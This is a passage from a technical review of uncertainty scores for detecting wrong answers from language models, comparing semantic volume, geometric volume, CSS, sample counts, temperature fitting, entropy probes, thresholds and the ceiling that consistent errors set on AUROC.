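Only the determinant depends on how widely the vectors spread. The matrix $V^\top V$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $VV^\top$, which resembles a covariance matrix, so a larger volume suggests a higher entropy. But this argument holds only when there are many more answers than dimensions, and Li, Yu and colleagues present it mainly as an aid to interpretation. They checked whether the vectors looked Gaussian, and 71.4% of the sets of sampled answers met their threshold for a good fit. That check is weak if it used 20 answers in 20 dimensions, because 20 points cannot determine the covariance in 20 dimensions.

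### Why dropping directions can improve the ranking

Like EigenScore, semantic volume adds up the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Projecting 20 answers to $d = 10$ leaves a 20-by-20 matrix with at most ten nonzero eigenvalues $\mu_k$:

$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \log(\mu_k + \epsilon) + 10\log\epsilon.$$

The last term is about −230 for every question, so only the spread in the ten remaining directions affects the ranking.

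Without dimension reduction, the directions with the smallest eigenvalues count as much as those with the largest. Doubling an eigenvalue adds 0.69 to the score whether it rises from 1 to 2 or from 0.001 to 0.002. Yet the tiny eigenvalues may reflect little more than wording, rather than the differences in meaning that the large ones usually reflect.

Suppose five answers to one question all name Canberra in varied wordings, and every pair has a cosine of 0.9. For another question, three answers name Canberra and two name Sydney, in almost uniform wording. The cosine is 0.98 between answers that name the same city and 0.5 between answers that name different cities. The table gives the sum of the log eigenvalues when the program keeps only the largest ones. The program does not subtract the average vector, and the sum leaves out the constant.

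| Directions kept | Unanimous answers | Split answers | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | Unanimous |
| 2 | −0.78 | 1.47 | Split |
| 3 | −3.08 | −2.44 | Split |
| 4 | −5.38 | −6.35 | Unanimous |
| 5 | −7.68 | −10.26 | Unanimous |

The split answers should score higher, but they do so only with two or three directions. With one direction, the score mainly measures what all the answers have in common. With four or five, the varied wording of the unanimous answers outweighs the disagreement about the city. Subtracting the average vector first removes most of what the answers share, and one direction is then enough.

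Other aggregators are less sensitive to wording. *Embedding Trust* (2025) uses *semantic isotropy*, the von Neumann entropy of the cosine matrix divided by the logarithm of the number of answers, without PCA. With all five directions kept, it is 0.24 for the unanimous answers and 0.38 for the split ones, which is the right order. A tiny eigenvalue adds almost nothing to the entropy, so the entropy doesn't need the correction that PCA makes to the log-determinant here.

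### When the model repeats itself word for word

Exact duplicates have identical vectors, and each repeat adds a zero eigenvalue. The score then includes $\log\epsilon$, about −23, for each one. The following scores use no PCA and assume a cosine of 0.9 between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" and 0.5 between different cities:

| Five answers | Semantic volume |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" five times | −90.5 |
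| "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" once | −69.4 |
| "Canberra" four times, "Sydney" once | −68.0 |
| Five different cities | −1.7 |

Rewording one answer raises the score by 21, almost as much as changing the city in it. When many answers are identical, semantic volume is therefore close to a count of distinct texts. That count can still be a useful signal, because a model that has learned a one-word answer often repeats it exactly. But semantic volume is less directly linked to semantic entropy than Li, Yu and colleagues suggest when they call semantic entropy a special case of their method.

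They argue that $\epsilon$ is too small to affect the result, because it is negligible beside the largest eigenvalue of the cosine matrix. But duplicate answers make the smallest eigenvalues zero, and $\epsilon$ is not negligible beside those, so its value sets the penalty for each repeat. They also report that exact repeats were rare in their data, but in one of their examples, which asks which country contains the river Ebro, all five sampled answers are "Spain".

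PCA limits this effect if it keeps few enough directions. With 20 answers and $d = 10$, every question has at least ten zero eigenvalues. A question with 12 distinct texts then normally receives as many penalties as one with 20, and only questions with fewer than ten distinct texts receive more.

### How well semantic volume detects wrong answers

Li, Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to draw 20 answers per TriviaQA question and 15 per SQuAD question, and embedded them with an encoder of 1.5 billion parameters. They used 2,500 right and 2,500 wrong answers from each dataset. They also repeated the TriviaQA experiment with a larger answering model. The AUROCs were:

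| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 1B, SQuAD | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic volume | 0.797 | 0.688 | 0.797 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.739 | 0.649 | 0.732 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.733 | 0.624 | 0.787 |

Semantic volume outperforms semantic entropy by 0.04 to 0.065. Its advantage over lexical similarity, a plain average of word overlap, falls from 0.064 to 0.010 with the larger model. The correctness labels came from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in the conference version of the paper that human checkers agreed with the labels on 95.1% of 1,000 examples, so label errors are probably a smaller problem here than in experiments with long answers.

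The evidence on PCA itself is more limited. Li, Yu and colleagues show its benefit only as F1 curves. F1 here combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. The compressed vectors did better than the originals, but the gains levelled off as $d$ changed, and the best value of $d$ depended on the task. The method beat various baselines even without PCA, so compression cannot explain all of its lead.

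For their other task, detecting ambiguous questions, Li, Yu and colleagues kept ten directions instead of 20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each question 20 times with added context, and semantic volume measured how far the rewrites diverged. For example, it rewrote "What is the theme of Togetherness?" as questions about a television series, a novel and a jazz album.

They also used this task to compare encoders:

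| Encoder | Length of vector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 1,536 | 58.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 3,584 | 58.1% | 68.0% |
| NV-Embed | 4,096 | 58.4% | 67.9% |

The larger encoders made almost no difference, but the test could not have shown a large one. Half the questions were ambiguous, so a program that flagged every question as ambiguous would have an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. The comparison is also weak evidence about detecting wrong answers, where an encoder has to distinguish one name or date from another.

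### Geometric volume: measuring a hull

Phillips and colleagues replace the box with a *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains a set of points. Their program embeds 20 answers with the same 1.5-billion-parameter encoder and uses PCA to reduce each vector to 15 coordinates. It then looks for 16 *archetypes*, extreme points that together describe the whole set.

If the rows of $X$ are the compressed answers, *archetypal analysis* chooses matrices $A$ and $B$ to minimise

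$$\lVert X - ABX \rVert^2,$$

where every row of $A$ and $B$ contains nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The archetypes are the rows of $BX$, so each is a weighted average of the answers. The weights in $A$ then rebuild each answer, as closely as possible, as a weighted average of the archetypes.

With $K$ archetypes, the hull has $m = K - 1$ dimensions, provided that none of the archetypes is redundant. Its volume and the resulting uncertainty score, *geometric volume*, are

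$$\text{Vol} = \frac{1}{m!}\sqrt{\det(E^\top E)}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{m}\log(\text{Vol} + \epsilon),$$

where the columns of $E$ are the edges from one archetype to each of the others. Phillips and colleagues prove that the entropy of any distribution confined to the hull is at most the logarithm of its volume, and equals it only if the distribution is uniform. A large hull therefore permits high entropy but doesn't guarantee it. The hull also ignores how many answers sit at each corner, so four answers to one count the same as three to two.

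The factor $m!$ is the ratio of the parallelepiped's volume to that of the hull with the same edges. It is 2 for a triangle, 6 for a tetrahedron, and about 1.3 trillion in 15 dimensions. Phillips and colleagues argue that the hull gives a tighter bound on entropy, but this cannot by itself improve AUROC. If every hull has 15 dimensions, the factor changes every log-volume by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. A more relevant difference is that $E$ uses the distances between archetypes, whereas semantic volume uses vectors from the origin.

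Repeated answers are a problem here too, because two distinct texts form a line and three form a triangle, and neither has any volume in 15 dimensions. Phillips and colleagues measure the hull in its own lower dimension when there are few archetypes. But doing the same for repeated answers would give two texts with embeddings at right angles a score of 0.35 and three a score of −0.07, so an additional meaning would lower the measured uncertainty.

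### Two conflicting tests of semantic volume

Phillips and colleagues also tested semantic volume and semantic entropy. On TriviaQA the AUROCs were:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Semantic volume | Geometric volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.753 | 0.744 | 0.767 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.756 | 0.749 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.842 | 0.808 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

Semantic volume scored lower than semantic entropy for all four models, whereas Li, Yu and colleagues found the reverse. Across TriviaQA and three sets of science and medical questions, semantic volume beat semantic entropy in only two of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Geometric volume beat semantic entropy in ten, and it matched or beat semantic volume in all 16.

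The models probably don't explain the reversal. Li, Yu and colleagues found semantic volume ahead by 0.065 with Llama 3 8B, while Phillips and colleagues found it behind by 0.042 with the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Both groups used TriviaQA, 20 samples at temperature 1, the same encoder and the same ROUGE-L threshold. The remaining possible explanations are the prompts and how each group implemented the two scores, including what it fitted PCA to. Each group was also testing its own method, so neither comparison is neutral.

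### Choosing the least suspicious answer

The archetypes also supply a score for each answer, *geometric suspicion*, which works like a confidence score in reverse. It combines three measures:

- the average squared distance from the answer to its five nearest neighbours;
- the distance from the answer to the average of all the answers;
- *usage rarity*, which is high if rebuilding the answer takes archetypes that the other answers rarely use.

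The program ranks the answers on each measure and converts each rank into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, with low values for the most unusual answers. The suspicion score is −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the three $p$ values. In the Australian example, with ideal embeddings, one archetype per city and two neighbours instead of five, each Sydney answer has $p = 0.5$ on all three measures and a suspicion score of 4.16, while each Canberra answer has $p = 1$ on all three and a score of 0.

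Phillips and colleagues used the score to replace a model's original answer with its least suspicious sample. They kept only questions whose samples included both right and wrong answers. Averaged over 16 combinations of model and dataset, the replacement lowered the share of wrong answers by 9.2 percentage points. Choosing the sample with the highest Deg confidence from an NLI model lowered it by 8.8 points, and using Ecc lowered it by 3.1. The three geometric measures together therefore did little better than Deg, which is an average similarity.

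### How few dimensions are too few?

Phillips and colleagues varied the number of PCA directions on TriviaQA. The AUROC for geometric suspicion measures how well the score separates right from wrong samples for the same question. The last column shows how much choosing the least suspicious sample reduces the share of wrong answers.

| Directions kept | Geometric volume, AUROC | Geometric suspicion, AUROC | Fall in wrong answers (points) |
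|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.519 | −1.8 |
| 5 | 0.746 | 0.534 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.752 | 0.552 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 0.753 | 0.559 | 6.8 |

Two directions are too few. Geometric volume loses 0.061, and choosing an answer by suspicion gives slightly worse results than keeping the original. Geometric volume barely improves after five directions, while suspicion continues to improve. This may be because a few large directions are enough to detect that the answers disagree, but identifying one unreliable answer takes finer detail.

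These results do not show that PCA helps, because the experiment did not include a version without it. The default setting reduces each embedding from 1,536 numbers to 15, but the 20 answers vary in at most 19 directions, so it discards at most the four in which they vary least.

The number of archetypes made even less difference. Geometric volume had an AUROC of 0.753 whether it used four, eight, 12 or 16, so representing the answers in more detail did not improve detection.

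Some earlier methods reduce the answers to two dimensions. Phillips and colleagues describe one by Catak and Kuzlu (2024) that projects the answers onto a plane, groups them into clusters and adds up the areas of the hulls around the clusters. This loses most of the directions and ignores the distance between clusters. Three near-identical answers for Canberra and two for Sydney form two tiny hulls, so the total area is close to zero however far apart the clusters are. The AUROC of 0.692 for two directions does not directly test this method, because it was measured with geometric volume, which draws one hull around all the answers.

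### Does the encoder matter for geometric volume?

Phillips and colleagues replaced their encoder with three smaller ones and tested each on two sets of medical questions, MedicalQA and K-QA. The AUROCs for geometric volume were:

| Encoder | Parameters | MedicalQA, GPT-4o mini | MedicalQA, Llama 3.1 8B | K-QA, GPT-4o mini | K-QA, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | 0.596 | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.704 |
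| Qwen3-Embedding | 600 million | 0.567 | 0.654 | 0.667 | 0.651 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 300 million | 0.615 | 0.665 | 0.707 | 0.659 |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.597 | 0.679 | 0.665 | 0.695 |

MiniLM averages 0.659 and the encoder nearly 70 times its size averages 0.663, so size matters little. But within a single column the best and worst encoders differ by 0.027 to 0.053, as much as many of the differences between detection methods. Some of this spread is noise, since K-QA has only 201 questions, but Phillips and colleagues' conclusion that performance is essentially unchanged across encoders is still too strong. All four encoders are general-purpose, so the results are compatible with the much larger gains that Hoche and colleagues reported from training an encoder to recognise matching answers.

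### CSS: compressing pairs of answers

*Contrastive semantic similarity* (CSS) uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. The encoder turns each answer into a vector of 512 numbers. For every pair of answers, Ao and colleagues multiply the two vectors entry by entry. They then use PCA to compress the 512 products to 64 numbers, rather than adding them up to get the usual dot product. The program converts these 64 numbers into one edge weight for the graph scores EigV, Deg and Ecc.

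PCA here works on pairs of answers, so the limit of 19 directions does not apply. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, plus 20 pairings of an answer with itself, and their products can vary in far more than 64 directions. The step therefore does reduce the dimension, even if PCA is run on the answers to only one question.

Ao and colleagues tested it with Ecc on answers to CoQA from three models. They also tried UMAP, a method that can follow curved patterns in the data and tries to keep neighbouring points together. The table adds Ecc with an NLI model from their main comparison. The AUROCs were:

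| Similarity for Ecc | LLaMA 13B | OPT 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.774 |
| CLIP, all 512 dimensions | 0.773 | 0.749 | 0.775 |
| CLIP, PCA to 128 | 0.783 | 0.768 | 0.785 |
| CLIP, PCA to 64 | 0.784 | 0.767 | 0.800 |
| CLIP, UMAP to 64 | 0.785 | 0.757 | 0.796 |

PCA to 64 dimensions raised AUROC by 0.011 to 0.026. Without PCA, CLIP only matched the NLI model, so on this dataset the advantage in AUROC came from PCA rather than from CLIP. Ao and colleagues credit CLIP's features for their method's success, but this comparison doesn't support that explanation.

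The gain may not extend to other aggregators. Ecc itself reduces dimension, and its cut-off makes it sensitive to small changes in the edge weights, so cleaner weights could help Ecc more than they help Deg. Ao and colleagues tried no size below 64 and did not repeat the test with EigV or Deg.

In a separate test without compression, they compared CLIP with three language encoders on LLaMA's answers to TriviaQA. The AUROCs ranged only from 0.862 for BERT, an older general-purpose language model, to 0.872 for CLIP. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, Deg averaged 0.801 with the compressed CLIP features and 0.792 with the NLI model.

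### The comparison that is missing

The papers seem to disagree about dimension partly because they compress different things. Phillips and colleagues discard at most four of 19 directions, and Ao and colleagues discard most of the detail in each pair. How much Li, Yu and colleagues discard depends on a choice they don't state. The papers' aggregators also respond differently to small directions.

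If PCA subtracts the average vector of each question's answers, the remaining vectors sum to zero, so the entries of their dot-product matrix do too. The average similarity over the whole matrix is then the same for every question, although the same subtraction can help a log-determinant.

None of these papers varies the encoder, the dimension and the aggregator together. A controlled test would use the same sampled answers and correctness labels for every combination. It would include a general encoder and one trained to compare answers, and aggregators based on the average, the entropy, the determinant and the graph. For each pairing of encoder and aggregator, it would fit PCA per question and over the whole dataset, with and without subtracting the average vector, and compare several dimensions with the uncompressed vectors. Researchers would need to choose the dimension on separate questions,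 because picking the best value on the test set could by itself produce a gain of 0.01 or 0.02.

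## How many samples are needed, and what do they cost?

The experiments described so far used between 5 and 20 answers per question. Every extra answer means running the model again, so a working system should generate no more than it needs. That number depends on the temperature and on whether the score only has to rank questions or also has to give the probability of an error.

### How quickly extra samples stop helping

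Lin and colleagues varied the number of sampled answers per question for LLaMA on TriviaQA. Three answers already gave a much higher AUARC than random rejection, and most scores improved further with more answers. The count of semantic sets performed worse as samples were added in this test, though across all their models and datasets its performance stayed roughly the same as samples were added.

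In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) drew between five and 25 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. AUROC, which measures ranking, barely changed with the number of samples, while calibration error fell until about ten samples and then levelled off. One likely reason is that a share of five samples can only be a multiple of 0.2, which is often enough to rank questions but too coarse to express a probability of 0.7.

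### Why small samples underestimate entropy

If a model gives one meaning with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, the true semantic entropy is 0.50 nats. The probability that five samples all express the first meaning is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, and the discrete semantic entropy estimated from them is then zero. The table shows how this changes with the number of samples.

| Samples | Chance of missing the second meaning | Average discrete semantic entropy |
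|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.47 |

The shortfall can affect AUROC only because it differs between questions. It tends to be larger for questions with many rare meanings, and it also varies by chance. With five samples, a third of questions like this one get the same score as questions to which the model always gives the same answer.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* tested five models with up to 12 billion parameters. It treated the semantic entropy of 100 samples as the true value and found that smaller samples underestimated it on average. The weighted version of semantic entropy, which uses token probabilities, fell short by about as much as the discrete version.

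### Estimating the meanings that never appeared

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. If they see many species only once, they have probably missed others. The paper applies this reasoning to the meanings of a model's answers. Its *semantic alphabet size* is the number of different meanings the model could produce for a question, and *sample coverage* is the fraction of those meanings that appear in the sample.

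Let $n$ be the number of samples, $k$ the number of clusters and $f_1$ the number of clusters that contain only one answer. The Good–Turing estimates of coverage and alphabet size are

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad \hat{S} = \frac{k}{\hat{C}} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}.$$

If four of five answers name Canberra and one names Sydney, coverage is 0.8 and the estimated alphabet size is 2.5. With a split of three to two, both meanings appear more than once, so the estimate is 2. With five different answers, coverage is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The paper therefore proposes a *hybrid* estimate, the larger of the Good–Turing estimate and EigV, the graded count of meanings. When all the answers differ, the hybrid uses EigV alone.

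The hybrid estimate $\hat{S}$ can then correct the entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of samples in cluster $i$, the program shrinks it to $q_i = k p_i/\hat{S}$, which leaves some probability for unseen meanings. It then computes

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{q_i \log q_i}{1 - (1 - q_i)^n}.$$

The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability $q_i$ appears at least once in $n$ samples. Dividing by it gives rare meanings extra weight, to make up for the sets of samples in which they don't appear.

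For the model with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an ideal similarity function, five samples give these scores:

| Split of the five answers | Probability | Discrete semantic entropy | Corrected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3, 2 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The corrected scores average 0.51, close to the true value of 0.50, because the correction overshoots when both meanings appear. It leaves the score unchanged when all five answers agree, since they contain no evidence of a second meaning. It also scores a set with one dissenting answer higher than a more evenly split set, which reverses the usual order.

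In the paper's tests with ten samples, the correction brought the entropy closer to the 100-sample value in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral on BioASQ's life-science questions, for example, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. The correction was sometimes too large. On three questions for Gemma 3 12B, a very rare meaning appeared in the first ten samples, and the corrected entropy was far too high even with 100 samples.

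A more accurate entropy need not be a better detector. The researchers compared the AUROCs of 11 scores in pairs and combined the results into a ranking, with a margin of error for each rank:

| Score | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|
| EigV | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid alphabet size | 1–4 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 3–4 |
| Corrected entropy | 4–5 |
| Semantic nearest neighbor entropy | 6 |
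| Semantic entropy, weighted or discrete | 7–11 |
| Number of semantic sets | 7–11 |
| Good–Turing alphabet size | 7–11 |

The corrected entropy outperformed both ordinary versions of semantic entropy. But the Good–Turing estimate was no better than a plain count of clusters. EigV, which doesn't account for unseen meanings, was at least as good as the hybrid. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from EigV's graded similarities rather than the correction for coverage.

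### What goes wrong at low and high temperatures

At a temperature close to zero, the samples are nearly identical, so they don't show whether the model is uncertain. At a high temperature, unlikely tokens appear so often that the samples can contradict each other even on questions the model answers reliably at lower temperatures. For each of two questions, the table gives the chance that five samples disagree, assuming the question has two possible answers and a single token decides between them.

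| Temperature | Preferred answer has probability 0.99 at temperature 1 | Preferred answer has probability 0.8 at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Under 0.1% | 26% |
| 1 | 5% | 67% |
| 2 | 38% | 86% |

Of these three settings, temperature 1 separates the two questions best. At 0.5 the program usually misses the model's uncertainty about the second question, and at 2 it often finds disagreement among the answers to the first. The risk from high temperatures grows with answer length, because each token is another chance to sample an odd one.

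### Fitting one temperature

Most researchers choose a temperature by convention, usually 0.5 or 1. Lamb and colleagues instead fitted a temperature for each model and dataset. They took about 60,000 questions with reference answers and looked for the temperature $T$ that made those answers most probable, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; T),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reference answer. If a model puts too much probability on wrong tokens, a higher temperature reduces this loss. They also tried a variant that penalises confidence only where the model's top token is wrong, and used 2,000 further questions to choose between the settings.

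They then drew ten answers per question at the fitted temperature and clustered them with an NLI model. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. Calibration error here is the gap between the share of samples in the largest cluster and how often that cluster's answer is right. The AUROCs measure how well discrete semantic entropy predicts whether a separate answer is correct.

| Dataset (fitted temperature) | Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted |
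|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (1.80) | Calibration error | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| | AUROC | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions (2.41) | Calibration error | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| | AUROC | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD (1.75) | Calibration error | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| | AUROC | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

Compared with temperature 1, fitting the temperature improved AUROC on all three datasets and reduced calibration error by about two thirds or more on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On SQuAD, the model was given the passage and answered about 94% of questions correctly, so its calibration had little room to improve.

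The results at temperature 0.5 are puzzling. Qwen answered only a third of the Natural Questions correctly, so its calibration error of 0.487 at temperature 1 must come mainly from overconfidence. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 should make the samples agree more and the overconfidence worse, yet the error fell to 0.319. Raising the temperature to 2.41 also reduced the error. Lamb and colleagues do not explain why both changes help. Until someone does, the comparison with temperature 1 is easier to trust than the comparison with 0.5.

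The gains also varied between models. For Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, the share of samples in the largest cluster had an AUROC of 0.728 at the fitted temperature and 0.748 at a temperature of 0.5.

Two adjustments that were more flexible did worse overall. One used a small network to choose a different temperature for each token, and the other rescaled the score of every token in the vocabulary separately. The network reached almost zero loss on its training questions, but this did not carry over to the semantic scores. Lamb and colleagues suggest that it learned to predict punctuation and filler words, which are frequent but have little to do with whether an answer is right.

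They also tried taking the answer to grade from the largest cluster instead of generating it separately. This raised the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy at the fitted temperature from 0.707 to 0.780 on SQuAD, but only from 0.849 to 0.853 on TriviaQA. Some of the gain may come from lenient grading, since they checked up to four answers from the cluster and accepted the cluster if any was right.

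Fitting a temperature this way requires the model's token probabilities. A user who has only the text could instead try several temperatures on labelled questions and keep the best, if the vendor lets users change the setting.

### What ten samples cost

Sampling ten answers takes ten runs of the answering model, plus one more if the system generates its final answer separately. Filling in a complete similarity matrix for the 45 pairs of answers takes 90 NLI judgements, while computing semantic entropy can take as few as 18.

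Generating the answers usually takes longer than comparing them. With 13-billion-parameter models, Lin and colleagues needed 2 to 11 seconds to generate 20 answers to a question and about 0.8 seconds for the 380 NLI judgements, so generation took 71% to 93% of the total time. Generation was slowest on CoQA, where the model has to read a story first. Replacing the NLI model with an encoder speeds up only the comparison.

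A program can save more by adapting the number of samples to the question. For example, it could draw three answers, stop if they agree and otherwise continue to ten. If the model's preferred answer has a probability of 0.99, this rule uses 3.2 samples on average. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, the rule uses 6.4 samples on average but misses the disagreement 52% of the time, compared with 11% if the program always draws ten. The rule therefore uses few samples on easy questions but is weakest when the model is only moderately unsure.

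### Predicting the score from a single pass

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid repeated sampling once a system is in use. They use a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the model's hidden states, to predict whether semantic entropy would be high across several sampled answers.

To train the probe, they collect a set of questions and do the following for each:

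1. Generate one answer by always choosing the likeliest token, and save a hidden state from one layer of the model.
2. Draw ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
3. Label the entropy "high" or "low", using a cut-off that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible.

For example, if five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.50, 1.05 and 1.61, the best cut-off lies between 0.50 and 1.05. A logistic regression then learns to predict from the hidden state whether the entropy is above the cut-off. For a new question, it gives the probability that the entropy is high, with almost no extra computation.

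The hidden state can come from the end of the answer or from the last token of the question. In the second case, a system could decide to look up a source without first generating an answer.

The probe needs no correctness labels, so it can train on any suitable questions, including ones with no known answer. Kossen and colleagues argue that this also makes it more robust, because a model's uncertainty depends on the model itself and should be reflected in its hidden states, while the truth of an answer also depends on the outside world. In their tests on four question-answering datasets, semantic entropy probes transferred better to new datasets than probes trained directly on correctness, but they did not match methods that draw ten samples. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which applies the probes to systems that answer from retrieved documents, puts the loss at about 10% of precision, a figure taken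 from earlier work.

Training the probe takes ten samples for every training question. The probe makes up for this sampling once it has handled about as many new questions as it was trained on. It needs access to the model's internals, and each model needs its own probe. The amortised version of semantic embedding uncertainty similarly requires training up front to reduce sampling later.

### Setting a threshold

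To use a score, someone has to decide how high it must be before the system withholds an answer. This takes questions with known answers. The following invented results are for 1,000 questions with five samples each, scored by discrete semantic entropy:

| Score | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy at this score | Accuracy if the system accepts this score and lower ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 540 | 90% | 90% |
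| 0.50 | 150 | 105 | 70% | 86% |
| 0.67 | 100 | 55 | 55% | 82% |
| 0.95 or more | 150 | 30 | 20% | 73% |

If at least 85% of the answers given to users must be right, the system can accept scores up to 0.50 and will answer 75% of the questions. The fourth column lists the chance that a new answer with a given score is right, which is about 70% for a score of 0.50. Lin and colleagues report that a simple conversion makes their confidence scores match the actual chance of a correct answer.

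The number of labelled questions limits how precise these figures can be. The 86% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 questions and about 4 with 100.

A threshold also applies only to the settings used to choose it. Drawing ten samples instead of five raises the average entropy even if the model stays the same, and a different temperature, prompt or NLI model can shift the scores too. Refusals need separate treatment. When Lamb and colleagues checked the clusters for 100 questions, 6% were wrong, mostly because the NLI model had put differently worded versions of "I don't know" in separate clusters. A system that treats these as ordinary answers would score a model that consistently declines to answer as inconsistent.

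### What happens when the questions change

Suppose the questions in the example get harder, so that the model gets 40% of them right instead of 73%, but right and wrong answers are each spread over the four score levels in the same proportions as before. AUROC is then unchanged, but the accuracy of the accepted answers falls from 86% to 60%, and an answer with a score of zero has a 69% chance of being right instead of 90%. A good AUROC on the new questions would therefore not show that the threshold still works.

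Other settings, such as temperature, can also depend on the dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, Lamb and colleagues fitted temperatures of 1.26 on TriviaQA, 1.38 on SQuAD and 2.00 on Natural Questions. They defend refitting for every dataset as a lightweight form of the adaptation that developers already do when they fine-tune a model for a new task. That is reasonable if the new task comes with labelled examples. But a general-purpose chat system receives a changing mixture of questions, so its operators would have to keep labelling recent ones to know whether the threshold still works.

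## Which wrong answers do these scores miss?

Suppose one model always answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and another always answers "Sydney". With an ideal similarity function, both get the lowest possible uncertainty score, and no improvement to the aggregator can separate them.

A better similarity function doesn't help either. Hoche and colleagues count it as a success that their trained encoder groups identical wrong answers together, because aggregators rely on that grouping. But the more reliably an encoder does this, the more certain a repeated mistake looks. Real scores for the two models may still differ slightly, since paraphrases rarely get a similarity of exactly 1 and some methods also use token probabilities. If those small differences did help identify correct answers, it would not be because of agreement in meaning.

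### A ceiling on AUROC

Let $f$ be the share of wrong answers whose samples all agree. A wrong answer with unanimous samples has the lowest possible score, so at best it ties with a right answer whose samples are also unanimous, which AUROC counts as half. The remaining wrong answers can at best outrank every right one. Therefore

$$\text{AUROC} \le (1 - f) \cdot 1 + f \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{f}{2}.$$

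If $f = 0.3$, no score based purely on agreement can exceed 0.85.

The ceiling is lower if the samples for some right answers disagree, because a unanimous wrong answer is then scored as more reliable than those right answers. If $g$ is the share of right answers with unanimous samples, the ceiling becomes $1 - f + fg/2$. With $f = 0.3$ and $g = 0.7$, it is about 0.81.

In the invented example of choosing a threshold, 60 of the 270 wrong answers and 540 of the 730 right ones had a score of zero. The AUROC therefore could not exceed 0.86, and no threshold could raise the accuracy of the accepted answers above 90%.

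Given a measured AUROC, the formula also implies that $f$ is at most $2(1 - \text{AUROC})$. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so on average at most 42% of the wrong answers can have had samples that all fell into one cluster. The true share was probably lower, because semantic entropy also ranks some other wrong answers badly.

### How often do models repeat a mistake?

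Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. So consistent errors make up a larger share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 400 errors, 100 of them consistent, and a larger one makes 200, again with 100 consistent. The highest possible AUROC falls from 0.875 to 0.75, even though the larger model is better.

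These counts depend on the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, and some errors that look consistent at that temperature would vary at 1.

Their models date from 2024. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how different causes of uncertainty affect these scores, allows a rough check on a later model, GPT-4.1. On questions with a single right answer, the number of semantic sets had an AUROC of 0.822 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.620 for GPT-4.1. The reversed formula implies that at most 36% of Llama's errors and at most 76% of GPT-4.1's had unanimous samples. The GPT-4.1 figure is very imprecise because the model made only 28 errors on 539 questions.

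Tan and colleagues also measured how badly detectors handle consistent errors. They built one test set in which every wrong answer was a consistent error and another in which every wrong answer was inconsistent. Averaged over four models and two datasets, the AUROCs were:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
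| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

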